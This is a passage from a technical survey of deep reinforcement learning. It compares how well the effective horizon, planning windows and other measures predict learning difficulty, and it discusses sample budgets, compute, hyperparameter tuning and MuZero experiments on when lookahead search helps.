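The third task has the same rewards but gives them all at the end of the episode. W rises to T, because an agent that ignores the end sees no rewards. H does not change, because GORP plays every episode to the end and adds up the rewards.

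The fourth task is the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. At two decisions a second, those steps last 25 seconds. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ environment steps, but PPO and DQN both solved the task in fewer than 1.5 million.

| Task | Episode length | W | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewarded sequence | T | T | about T |
| A reward for each right action | T | 1 | small; grows at most with log T |
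| The same rewards, paid at the end | T | T | small; grows at most with log T |
| Freeway, first 50 steps | 50 | 44 | at most 10.2 |

(A tighter calculation reduces the last figure to 8.1.)

Estimating an action's value from random play can also be badly misleading. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which one sequence of T actions earns 1 at the end, but a different first action earns 0.75 immediately and nothing later. With two actions and ten steps, the right first action earns an average of only 1/512 if the agent plays randomly afterwards. Each further step of lookahead doubles this estimate, but with nine steps it is still 0.5. An agent that uses these estimates therefore takes the 0.75 unless it looks all ten steps ahead.

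This trap cannot occur when the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal within the time limit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that all such tasks are 1-QVI-solvable if later rewards are not discounted, because random play has some chance of success exactly when success is still possible. This includes a Sokoban level that gives a reward only for solving it. Random play never succeeds after a push that makes the level unsolvable, but it occasionally does after a safe push, so one step of lookahead is enough to tell the two apart.

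This does not make Sokoban easy, because random play may succeed so rarely that nobody could measure the difference. If its chance of success is at least p after every action that leaves the goal within reach, then

H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T) / p)

With four actions, 100 steps and a chance of one in a billion, the limit is about 17, even though k is 1. So a small k is not enough to make a task easy.

### The BRIDGE study

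To find out which measure best predicts real learning, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks. It consists of 67 tasks based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of computer-generated games) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. A program visited every reachable state and recorded where each action led and its reward. The number of states per task ranged from tens to tens of millions. To keep the tasks manageable, they limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, and in most of the Atari games each action lasted half a second.

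They then trained PPO and DQN on each task for up to five million steps. The table shows how often PPO found an optimal policy, depending on whether it was optimal to choose the action with the highest value under random play.

| Is it optimal to follow the values of random play? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead and assuming random play after that. PPO solved 77% of these tasks and 29% of the others.

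Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the number of steps each formula predicts with the number that PPO and DQN needed. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the formula put the solved tasks in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last two columns show the factor by which the typical prediction was wrong.

| Formula | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
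|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| States × actions × T | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Planning window, T²Aᵂ | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon, T²Aᴴ | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

PPO's results predicted DQN's with a correlation of 0.77, and H predicted the order about as well. H was also smaller than W in 82% of tasks. The worst-case formula was almost useless for predicting whether an agent would succeed at all. With the best possible cut-off, it was right about PPO 63% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting success and 86% for H.

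The advantage of H over W was less clear when the researchers changed the rewards. They made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for progress, such as picking up a key or moving towards the goal. H predicted the effect on PPO better than W did (correlations of 0.48 for H and 0.20 for W), but W predicted the effect on DQN better (0.35 for H and 0.70 for W).

The results for different lengths of Freeway show how little episode length determines the other quantities:

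| Episode length | Smallest k | W | Upper limit on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 44 | 8.1 |
| 70 | 1 | 66 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 39 | 67 | 55.4 |
| 200 | 3 | 150 | 30.3 |

As the episode lengthens from 20 to 70 steps, W grows almost in proportion while H hardly changes. k and the limit on H jump at 100 steps, then fall again at 200, possibly because the 100-step time limit cuts off the game mid-crossing, so the agent may have to plan precisely to fit in one more crossing. If so, the difficulty at 100 steps comes from the experimenter's choice of time limit.

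Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate H for full-length Atari games because they have too many states. Instead, they ran GORP with k = 1, which looks one step ahead and then acts randomly, on deterministic versions of seven games lasting up to 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. It did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in three more, so this method can compete with standard learning algorithms even in games this long.

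### Tasks with chance in them

GORP depends on being able to return to exactly the same state, so it doesn't work when actions have random results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues adapted the idea to such tasks in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023). They made the BRIDGE tasks random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. In more than half of these versions, choosing the action with the highest value under random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

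The SQIRL algorithm trains a neural network to predict the returns of random play, so it can estimate values for states it has never seen. SQIRL then applies k−1 rounds of Q-value iteration to the network's predictions. The SQIRL paper defines a new version of the effective horizon for these tasks, k + log_A(1/Δ²). Here Δ is the smallest margin in Qᵏ between a best action and the next best, and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the margin is narrow, the network must be more accurate, which takes more samples.

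PPO solved 96 of the 155 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. However, the researchers tuned SQIRL's depth and number of episodes separately for each task, and adjusted PPO and DQN only slightly. SQIRL's success is therefore better evidence of why learning works on these tasks than of which algorithm to use.

SQIRL also shows that an agent can look ahead during training. It used depths of up to five, carried out as rounds of updates to a network. When it acts, SQIRL simply takes the action with the highest learned value.

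### What H does not measure

H is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires a full table of the task. H also depends on how the agent explores. If the agent starts with a policy trained on human play instead of acting at random, useful sequences become more likely and H can fall, even though the task is the same. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 82 tasks with pre-trained policies and found that H predicted the change in learning time well. W cannot predict any such change because it does not depend on the exploration policy.

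H also does not account for generalization, the ability to use what worked in one state in similar states. For the first 30 steps of Pong, the formula based on H predicts about five billion environment steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks reused the skill of hitting the ball once they had learned it, whereas GORP had to learn each hit separately.

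H predicts how hard a task is to learn without a model, but not whether a trained agent benefits from search, and this is its most important limitation here. For the lock that opens after 20 correct digits, with ten possible digits at each step, H is close to 20, and finding the code by random trials is hopeless. But an agent that already knows the code can open the lock with a stored list of 20 digits. A task can therefore have a large H because its solution is hard to discover, even if that solution is easy to store.

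Search may still help when H is small. Even if the values of random play rank the actions correctly, a network may be too small to represent those values accurately in every state, and search could then correct some of its mistakes.

H does describe how much simulation one kind of search needs. An agent with an exact simulator could run GORP's comparison before each action, using about Aᴴ simulated episodes each time. For the 50-step version of Freeway, that is up to about 7,300 episodes. This figure applies to an agent that has only random play to judge the states it reaches. A trained value function could make most of those episodes unnecessary, if the network can represent a good enough one.

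### When the values are too complex for a network

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task that is simple to model but has an extremely complicated Q-function. The state is a number between 0 and 1, which one can write in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃…, where each digit is 0 or 1. The agent has two actions:

- Action 0 moves all the digits one place to the left and drops the first.
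- Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴺ, where N is the discount horizon.

Ignoring carries, the addition flips the Nth digit of the new state. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit of its current state is 1, and a small penalty for using action 1. A flipped digit takes N−1 further moves to reach the front, so the agent must act long before each reward. The best policy is to use action 1 exactly when digit N+1 of the current state is 0.

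The model needs only two or three straight lines for each action. But digit N+1 switches repeatedly between 0 and 1 as the number increases from 0 to 1, so the best policy divides that interval into 2ᴺ⁺¹ pieces. At γ = 0.9, N is 10 and there are 2,048 pieces, while at γ = 0.99 there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Dong and colleagues prove that any policy achieving at least 92% of the best return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with N. A network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d+1 pieces, so it would need exponentially many units to reach that return.

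Lookahead reduces this burden. After k moves, the digit that matters is k places closer to the front, so the values at the edge of the search can be less detailed. Dong and colleagues prove that with k steps of lookahead, a Q-function with 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is enough to act optimally. At N = 10, three steps reduce the requirement from 2,048 pieces to 256. Lookahead takes more computation, however, because an agent that tries every sequence of k moves must compare 2ᵏ of them.

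The example shows that search can make up for a limited network, but the limitation depends on how the network receives the state. If the input were a list of binary digits instead of a single number, the network could read digit N+1 directly. A network with about N layers could also represent the Q-function by imitating the steps of the calculation. Dong and colleagues tried such a design on a related task and found it hard to train.

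They also checked whether complicated Q-functions arise in tasks not built to produce them. Of 1,000 random tasks whose models had at most four pieces per action, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they designed the generator to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% of the tasks had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

For one of these tasks, the best policy had 765 pieces and the Q-function about 40,000. DQN did not find a nearly optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units and a million episodes. Two algorithms that used a learned model only for background planning also failed. Dong and colleagues then gave DQN a planner to use when acting. The planner tried sequences of actions in a learned model and applied DQN's values at the end of each sequence. With three steps of lookahead, the agent was close to optimal.

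DQN's failure has been interpreted as a sign that the network could not represent the Q-function, but this is probably only part of the explanation. A network with 16,384 hidden units can produce more than enough pieces to represent a policy with 765 pieces, and to act well it only needs to rank the two actions correctly. DQN tries to learn the full Q-function, which is much more complicated, so the training method may have been as much of an obstacle as the size of the network.

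Results on more realistic tasks also suggest that the benefit of lookahead depends on training. Four steps of lookahead improved scores on a simulated humanoid robot but helped little on simpler robots. Dong and colleagues tested realistic tasks, including one in which a robot hand turns a cube, and found none whose Q-function was too complex for a large network to represent. On these tasks, lookahead helped a model-free algorithm called SAC (soft actor-critic) learn from fewer samples, but gave no improvement once SAC had trained for long enough.

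Dong and colleagues point out that a model may instead be more complicated than the Q-function if parts of the state are hard to predict but do not affect the rewards. A robot can decide to pick up a cup without predicting how the leaves outside the window will move. A planner that tries to model everything would then have a harder learning problem than a method that learns only the Q-function.

### Measuring depth with an agent's own values

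A better measure of the need for search would use values that an agent can learn. One could train an agent without search, freeze its value function, give it an accurate model, and then increase its search depth until its decisions stopped improving. That depth would be the task's lookahead depth for that value function. W and k are calculated in a similar way, but W uses no values beyond the window and k uses the values of random play.

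The measurement should be repeated with more training and a larger network. If the useful depth falls to zero, as it did for SAC on the robot tasks, search was compensating for too little training. If it levels off above zero, search is providing something that this kind of network and training does not. Only the second result would be evidence that such an agent needs search for the task, and even then a different network or input might remove the need.

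Averaging the required lookahead depth across decisions could hide the ones that matter. In the task with an immediate reward of 0.75, the agent faces a competing reward only at the first decision, provided it chooses correctly there. A useful report would therefore give the depth needed at each decision and the reward lost by choosing wrongly. Measuring that depth requires an accurate model and a search good enough to find the best sequence, since a failure of either could make deeper lookahead seem useless.

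## Sample budget, compute and tuning as hidden causes

Most published comparisons give every agent the same sample budget, a fixed number of environment steps to learn from. This allows fewer attempts at longer tasks, which makes them harder for a reason unrelated to looking ahead. With 100,000 steps, an agent gets 1,000 attempts at a 100-step task but only 100 attempts at a 1,000-step task.

A longer version of the maze's corridor shows how this can create a false effect of horizon. Suppose the goal is d moves from the start and, as before, the agent always walks the direct route and each update completely overwrites the old value. With a backup length of 1, the agent needs d episodes before the start has a value above 0. Each episode takes d steps, so learning takes d² steps. With a backup length of n, learning takes about d²/n steps.

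| Distance to goal | Attempts in 100,000 steps | Attempts needed, n = 1 | Attempts needed, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Both agents learn the short corridor within the budget, but only the agent with n = 10 learns the long one. A graph of the results would show a gap between the agents that grows with the horizon, although neither agent searches. If the better agent also had a planner, readers would probably attribute the gap to the planner. Extra updates have the same effect as a longer backup. An agent with n = 1 that goes through each episode's steps ten times also learns the long corridor in 100 attempts.

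Real budgets have this problem too. *TD-MPC2* (2023), which introduced the planner of that name, tests how well a pretrained agent adapts to new tasks in 20,000 steps. That is 100 episodes in Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, but 20 in the DeepMind Control suite (DMControl), a set of simulated robots and simpler machines.

Giving each task the same number of episodes only partly solves the problem, because longer episodes supply more data, which the algorithm of Wang, Du and colleagues was designed to exploit. Repeating the comparison with several budgets is more informative. With a million steps, the agent with n = 1 also learns the long corridor and the gap disappears, so the gap reflected how fast the agents learn. A gap that remained at larger budgets would be better evidence that search matters, although a small network or poor settings could also cause it.

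### SimPLe against Rainbow

The best-documented case of a misleading budget comes from Atari. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), which learns to predict the next frames of a game and trains its policy on the predictions. With a budget of 100,000 interactions per game, or about two hours of play, SimPLe beat the leading model-free agents in most games, and in some by a factor of more than ten.

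One of those agents was Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, including longer backups. Like DQN, it learns by replaying recorded steps. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) explains why Rainbow's defeat was surprising. A store of recorded steps works like a model that is always right about the situations it contains. If an agent uses a learned model only to predict what follows those same situations, the model's errors should make its predictions worse to learn from than the records.

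They suspected the problem was Rainbow's settings, which its developers had chosen for 50 million interactions. With those settings, Rainbow collects 20,000 steps, a fifth of the smaller budget, before its first update, and then updates once every four steps.

In their rerun, Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps and then updated at every step. It replayed 3.2 million recorded steps, while SimPLe had used 15.2 million predicted ones, which also take more computation to produce. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead by 100,000. It scored higher in 16 of the 26 games in the paper's table, though the count given in the text is 17. Results varied widely by game. In Hero, Rainbow scored 6,857 to SimPLe's 1,295, but in Pong it lost almost every point while SimPLe won on average.

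In the rerun, van Hasselt and colleagues also changed one of the horizons, raising Rainbow's backup length from 3 to 20. With a backup length of 5, Rainbow did much worse and was about level with SimPLe, while 10 worked about as well as 20. Going back to one update every four steps hurt performance more than any of these changes in backup length. Making the batches four times as large, which kept the number of replayed steps the same, did not make up for the less frequent updates. More frequent updates therefore seem to explain most of the recovery, and longer backups most of the lead over SimPLe. The rerun also used a smaller network and a higher learning rate, and the tests did not isolate their effects.

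Neither agent searches when it acts, so this case concerns background planning. Much of the learned model's apparent advantage with scarce data in the first result came from how often the rival agent updated its network. In a small maze, van Hasselt and colleagues varied the number of updates per real step for an agent that replayed recorded experience and for one that used a learned model. Both improved at a similar rate as the number of updates rose.

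### BBF and the end of a gap

The 26 games and the limit of 100,000 interactions became a standard benchmark, Atari 100K. Scores are scaled so that 1 matches a human tester who had practised for about two hours, and an agent reaches human level when its average over the middle half of all runs is 1. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that, like MuZero, searches before each move, was the first agent to do so. For a time no model-free agent could match it, which might have suggested that agents need search when data are scarce.

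*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) used a model-free agent, BBF, to close the gap. BBF's network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width. The agent makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as the original Rainbow. Networks trained this intensively tend to overfit to their early experience, so BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates.

BBF also changes two of its horizons during training. In the first 10,000 updates after each reset, the backup length falls from 10 to 3 and the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the discount horizon from about 33 steps to about 333. Long backups speed up learning but lead to less accurate values, so BBF starts with long ones and then shortens them. It outperformed versions with a fixed backup length of 3 or 10 and versions with a fixed discount factor.

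EfficientZero and BBF get similar scores and, despite their different labels, have much in common. EfficientZero also uses a discount factor of 0.997, and both agents train their networks to predict their own future representations. They also replay similar amounts of data, since EfficientZero makes only 1.2 updates per step but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's.

BBF's score shows that an agent can reach this level on this budget without search. Search may still be useful to EfficientZero, since BBF's larger network may have made up for the lack of it. Murphy ranks BBF's components by importance, with the larger network, the extra updates and the resets first, the changing backup length fourth and the changing discount factor seventh.

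Schwarzer and colleagues developed BBF on the benchmark's 26 games, so they also tested it on 29 other Atari games. These were harder, but BBF's components helped even more on them. The researchers also found that a ranking can depend on the budget. BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, improved on an earlier agent, SPR, at 100,000 steps, but most of its advantage had disappeared by a million steps.

They described Atari 100K as apparently saturated in 2023, although no agent had reached human level in all 26 games without far more data. Murphy still listed BBF as the best agent on the benchmark in 2024, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) treats BBF as the design to build on. Since agents with and without search have both reached human level on Atari 100K, a high score there is weak evidence for either approach.

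The benchmark is also poorly suited to studying long episodes. A game can last up to 108,000 frames, or 27,000 decisions at four frames each, so an agent that always survived to the limit would play fewer than four games within the sample budget. In games that last until the player dies, a better agent gets fewer attempts from the same budget because it survives longer.

### Equal steps or equal compute

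Agents with equal scores after the same number of steps can use very different amounts of compute. Schwarzer and colleagues report that EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours on four GPUs and 512 CPU cores, or about 34 GPU-hours, while BBF needs 10 hours on half a GPU and a single CPU, or 5 GPU-hours.

In other cases the planner does better on both measures. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained agents to fly a simulated jet in formation with another aircraft, using a reward function learned from 1,000 judgements of which of two flights was better. They compared SAC, the model-free algorithm that Dong and colleagues also used, with PETS, which learns several models of the environment and uses them to plan each action. PETS learned the task in 200 episodes, while SAC needed about 50,000 to do equally well.

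PETS ran for between 25 minutes and an hour, and SAC for nine hours, so PETS was faster by a factor of roughly 10 to 20, less than a tenth of its lead in steps. In general, a planner that needs 250 times fewer steps finishes first only if each step takes less than 250 times as long. Bewley and colleagues tried to speed up SAC with a higher learning rate, but this made it unstable. The SimPLe case suggests also trying more updates per step. The experiment covers only one task, with episodes of 20 steps, so it cannot show how PETS's advantage changes with episode length.

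Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, give a formula for the computing that an agent without search needs to reach a target score:

compute ∝ replay ratio × network size × environment steps needed

Doubling the replay ratio therefore saves compute only if it more than halves the number of steps. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how hard steps are to collect. A fast simulator makes this easy, so it may be better to collect more steps than to make more updates per step. Steps are harder to collect on a real robot, which makes extra updates more attractive. Fu and colleagues represent this trade-off by minimising compute plus δ times the amount of data, where δ is the weight given to a step relative to a unit of compute. Changing δ can reverse the ranking of two agents on the same task.

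Fu and colleagues also found that an agent's settings affect one another. They varied the network's width from 256 to 4,096 units, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 and the replay ratio from 1 to 8. Small networks did worse with large batches, while large networks benefited from them, and a higher replay ratio lowered the largest useful batch size. The main cause was the quality of the value estimates that the network uses as its training targets. When they trained a second network to predict a small network's targets, the second network generalised poorly regardless of its size. So an experimenter who enlarges an agent's network or raises its replay ratio without adjusting the batch size may underestimate how much the change can help.

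The formula has no term for search, because the agents it describes choose actions directly. A planner's search can take a lot of compute. With its default settings, TD-MPC2 considers 512 sequences of three actions and refines them over six rounds. That comes to 9,216 predicted steps for every real action, or about 920 million over 100,000 actions. SimPLe used 15.2 million predicted steps in its whole training run, though each took more compute because it involved predicting an image. A learning curve plotted against environment steps would include TD-MPC2's 100,000 actions but none of the predicted steps. The agent also needs compute for search after training, for as long as it keeps planning.

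Even basic measures such as environment steps and replay ratios can be misleading. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020), a million environment steps gave each agent only 250,000 samples because the experiments used an action repeat of four. Measured in updates per step, DreamerV3 trains half as often as TD-MPC2, even though *TD-MPC2* reports a replay ratio of 512 for DreamerV3 and 1 for its own agent. DreamerV3's ratio counts replayed time steps, and a standard batch contains 1,024 of them, so a ratio of 512 means one update every two steps.

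### The tuning behind a result

A sample budget normally leaves out the steps researchers spend tuning an agent's settings. If they try 50 combinations for 100,000 steps each, an agent reported to learn in 100,000 steps took five million to produce. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) objects to this practice when the simulator is a stand-in for the real world. Researchers can reset a simulator for each combination and throw away the failures, but an agent that has to learn on the job bears the consequences of every attempt. An algorithm tuned this way may look better than one designed to work without tuning, even if the second would do better in practice.

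The amount of tuning also differs between agents in the same comparison. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tested automatic tuning methods with 16 or 64 training runs each, while one baseline's settings had taken 810 runs to find. It also warns that settings can overfit to the random seeds used to choose them and then do worse in training runs with new seeds.

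Planners have more to tune, because they need settings for the model and the search as well as for learning. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes model-based agents more sensitive to tuning. Its evidence comes from experiments with PETS in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021), where automatic tuning clearly beat the settings that human experts had chosen. On one running task, the tuned agent did so well that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow.

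The best settings differed from task to task. Zhang and colleagues also let some settings change during training, which improved results further, but the schedules they found did not transfer to other tasks, or even to new runs of the same task. This is a problem for any comparison across task lengths. If researchers tune a planner on 100-step tasks and test it on 1,000-step tasks, its score may fall because of the settings rather than the length. The same can happen to an agent without search.

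The discount factor may be one of the most important settings to tune. *BOAH* (2019), which introduces a set of tuning tools, applied them to PPO on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The discount factor mattered more than the batch size, learning rate or network size, accounting for 19% of the variation in results across the whole range of settings and 39% close to the best ones. An experimenter who tunes the discount factor for one agent and leaves it at 0.99 for another could create a large difference between them. However, this was a demonstration on a single easy task, and the ranking may differ elsewhere.

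Researchers often tune on one task and reuse the settings on others. Babaeizadeh and colleagues tuned on a simulated cheetah and reused the settings across seven robot tasks. They compared planners that differed only in their models and found that the data each agent collected for itself was another hidden cause. A model that predicted only rewards generally did worse than those that also predicted images. When all the models were trained on the same recorded data, it scored 996 out of 1,000 on a reaching task, within 3 points of the best. On the cheetah it was still far behind, with 217 against 503. Its poor exploration therefore explained the gap on some tasks but not others.

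The choice of benchmark can reverse the apparent effect of a setting. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) designed MR.Q to work with the same settings on 118 tasks, then changed the settings one at a time. MR.Q learns its representation by predicting several steps ahead. When they cut this to one step, its score rose by 0.07 on Gym, a set of walking and running tasks where 1 is the score of a standard algorithm, but fell by 0.33 on Atari, where 1 is human level. A backup length of 1 lowered the Atari score by 0.70 but the DMControl scores by only about 0.04 out of 1, so a researcher who tested only on DMControl might conclude that backup length hardly matters.

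Unequal tuning does not always favour the newer method. In the *TD-MPC2* experiments, SAC used settings chosen for particular tasks and TD-MPC2 used the same settings for every task, but TD-MPC2 did better in every group of tasks. Its lead is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of tuning for SAC, though this does not show that TD-MPC2's search caused it.

### Five agents and their horizons

The published defaults of five well-known agents show how many horizons can change when one agent replaces another. The discount horizon is in brackets. Time limits are in game frames for Atari and simulator steps for the robot tasks.

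| Agent | Training discount | Backup length | Rollout length in training | Search depth | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0.99 (100) | 3 | none | none | 108,000 (Atari) |
| MuZero, on Atari | 0.997 (333) | 10 | 5 | no fixed depth; 50 simulations per move | 108,000 (Atari) |
| DreamerV3 | 0.997 (333) | weighted average over 1 to 15 imagined steps | 15 | none | 108,000 (Atari); 1,000 (DMControl) |
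| TD-MPC2 | 0.95 to 0.995 (20 to 200) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1,000 (DMControl); 200 (Meta-World) |
| MR.Q | 0.99 (100) | 3 | 5, to train its representation only | none | 108,000 (Atari); 1,000 (DMControl, Gym) |

Suppose MuZero beats Rainbow on a game where rewards come late. MuZero searches and Rainbow does not, but MuZero's discount horizon and backup length are also more than three times as long. Either difference could help with late rewards without search. TD-MPC2 and MR.Q are more closely matched on DMControl, where both use a discount factor of 0.99, but their backup lengths still differ. Both also train by predicting a few steps ahead. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends MR.Q to many tasks at once, stresses that MR.Q uses these predictions only to shape its representation and never to plan.

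TD-MPC2 has a range of discount factors because it calculates γ from the expected episode length, T, counted in the agent's own decisions:

γ = 1 − 5/T, kept between 0.95 and 0.995

The discount horizon is therefore T/5 for episodes of 100 to 1,000 decisions. An episode in DMControl has 500 decisions, which gives γ = 0.99 and a discount horizon of 100. An episode in Meta-World has 100 decisions, which gives γ = 0.95 and a discount horizon of 20. Within this range, discounting to the start of an episode reduces a reward at its end to about 0.6% or 0.7% of its full weight.

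The rule is a sensible way to avoid setting γ by hand, but it makes the discount horizon depend on episode length. If an experimenter lengthens an episode from 100 decisions to 1,000, the discount horizon also rises tenfold, and the experimenter cannot tell from the results which change mattered. This happens even if the extra length is only a more generous time limit. Raising the maze's limit from 200 moves to 2,000, for example, would raise γ from 0.975 to 0.995. A second rule makes TD-MPC2 collect 5T steps, with a minimum of 1,000, before it starts learning. Those steps take up 1% of a budget of 100,000 decisions when T is 100 and 5% when T is 1,000.

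*TD-MPC2* gives SAC the same discount factors as its own agent, which removes one difference from that comparison. DreamerV3 keeps its own fixed settings.

TD-MPC2's search depth, however, stays at three steps regardless of episode length. If every step gives the same reward, the first three rewards make up about 14% of the discounted total at γ = 0.95, but only 1.5% at γ = 0.995. The other 98.5% comes from the learned value function, so on longer tasks TD-MPC2 depends less on rewards predicted during search and more on learned values.

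## Experiments that add or remove search

Comparing TD-MPC2 with MR.Q cannot show what search contributes, because the two agents also differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to run one agent with and without search, keeping the task, network, discount factor and sample budget the same.

Even this test can mix several effects, because an agent may use search in three ways. During training, search chooses the actions that generate the agent's data, and it can also supply the targets that the networks learn to match. At evaluation, it chooses the actions that are scored. If an experimenter removes search entirely and the score falls, the agent may have learned from worse data or worse targets. To find out whether a trained agent needs search when it acts, the experimenter has to keep search in training and remove it only at evaluation.

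### Three uses of search in MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these three jobs in MuZero. MuZero's network first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. The learned model predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and an action. The policy and value networks that guide the search also take hidden states as input.

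The search builds a tree through repeated simulations:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the branches already in the tree. At each state, take the action with the highest score.
2. On reaching an action that the search has not yet tried there, use the model to predict the state it leads to, and add that state to the tree.
3. Combine the predicted rewards along the path with the value of the new state, and update the average return of every action on the path.

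The score in the first step is approximately

average return + 1.25 × policy probability × √(visits to this state) / (1 + visits to this action)

The second term directs the search towards actions that the policy network gives high probability and the search has rarely tried. After a fixed number of simulations, between 10 and 150 in these experiments, MuZero chooses an action according to how often the search visited each one. Training then moves the policy network towards those visit counts, so the network learns to predict the outcome of the search, which is why MuZero can act without searching.

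Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that used the full search for targets, for data, for both or for neither. Versions that did not use the full search for targets calculated them by looking only one step ahead. The researchers compared the complete agent with these versions, which all acted from the policy network alone at evaluation.

The experiments used eight tasks: the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and three control tasks. In the control tasks, the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright and balance it (Acrobot), make a simulated cheetah run, and make a simulated humanoid stand up. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained network scores 0 and the complete agent scores 100.

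| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both, none at evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9x9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

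The version without full search in training or at evaluation had a median of 46.7. Using search throughout training raised this to 90.3, and searching at evaluation added the last 9.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from what search helped the networks learn. In Sokoban, an agent trained with full search solved 85% of levels without searching at evaluation, while agents with one-step targets solved none, even when search chose their training moves.

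Hamrick and colleagues conclude that only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at evaluation. Without search, the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and the win rate against a strong amateur Go program fell from 72% to 40%. The share of unsolved Sokoban levels rose from 3% to 15%, a smaller loss than in Acrobot or Go but still a fivefold increase in failures. Some of these losses may have occurred because, without search, the agent drew its actions at random from the policy network's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

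### Which horizon predicts the benefit?

The next table sorts these eight tasks by the points lost when the agent was evaluated without search. If longer tasks require search, some measure of length should produce the same order. In the tasks with simulated bodies, the force on each joint was divided into five levels, so each joint the agent controls multiplies the number of possible actions by five.

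| Task | Possible actions | Discount horizon | Points lost without search | Correlation with tree depth in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 5 | 200 | 67.4 | 0.55 |
| 9x9 Go | up to 82 | no discounting | 44.5 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | 200 | 12.3 | −0.01 |
| Sokoban | 5 | 100 | 11.9 | 0.59 |
| Ms. Pacman | up to 18 | 200 | 7.5 | 0.52 |
| Cheetah | 15,625 | 200 | 5.2 | −0.14 |
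| Minipacman | 5 | 33 | 3.2 | −0.88 |
| Hero | up to 18 | 200 | −0.3 | −0.27 |

The discount horizon does not predict the size of the loss, since five tasks share a horizon of 200 steps and their losses range from 0 to 67 points. The number of actions does not predict it either. Acrobot, Sokoban and Minipacman each have five actions but lost different amounts, and the humanoid has far more actions than any other task but lost only 12 points.

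Episode length also fails to predict how much search matters. The three control tasks have the same usual time limit of 1,000 simulator steps but very different losses. Search mattered much more in Go than in Atari, even though a game of Go on this small board normally ends within about a hundred moves and an Atari game can last for thousands of decisions.

Solution depth cannot rank the tasks because most have no solution to reach. Sokoban ends when every box is in place, but the cheetah earns reward for as long as it runs, and in Go the opponent's replies can change the length of the game.

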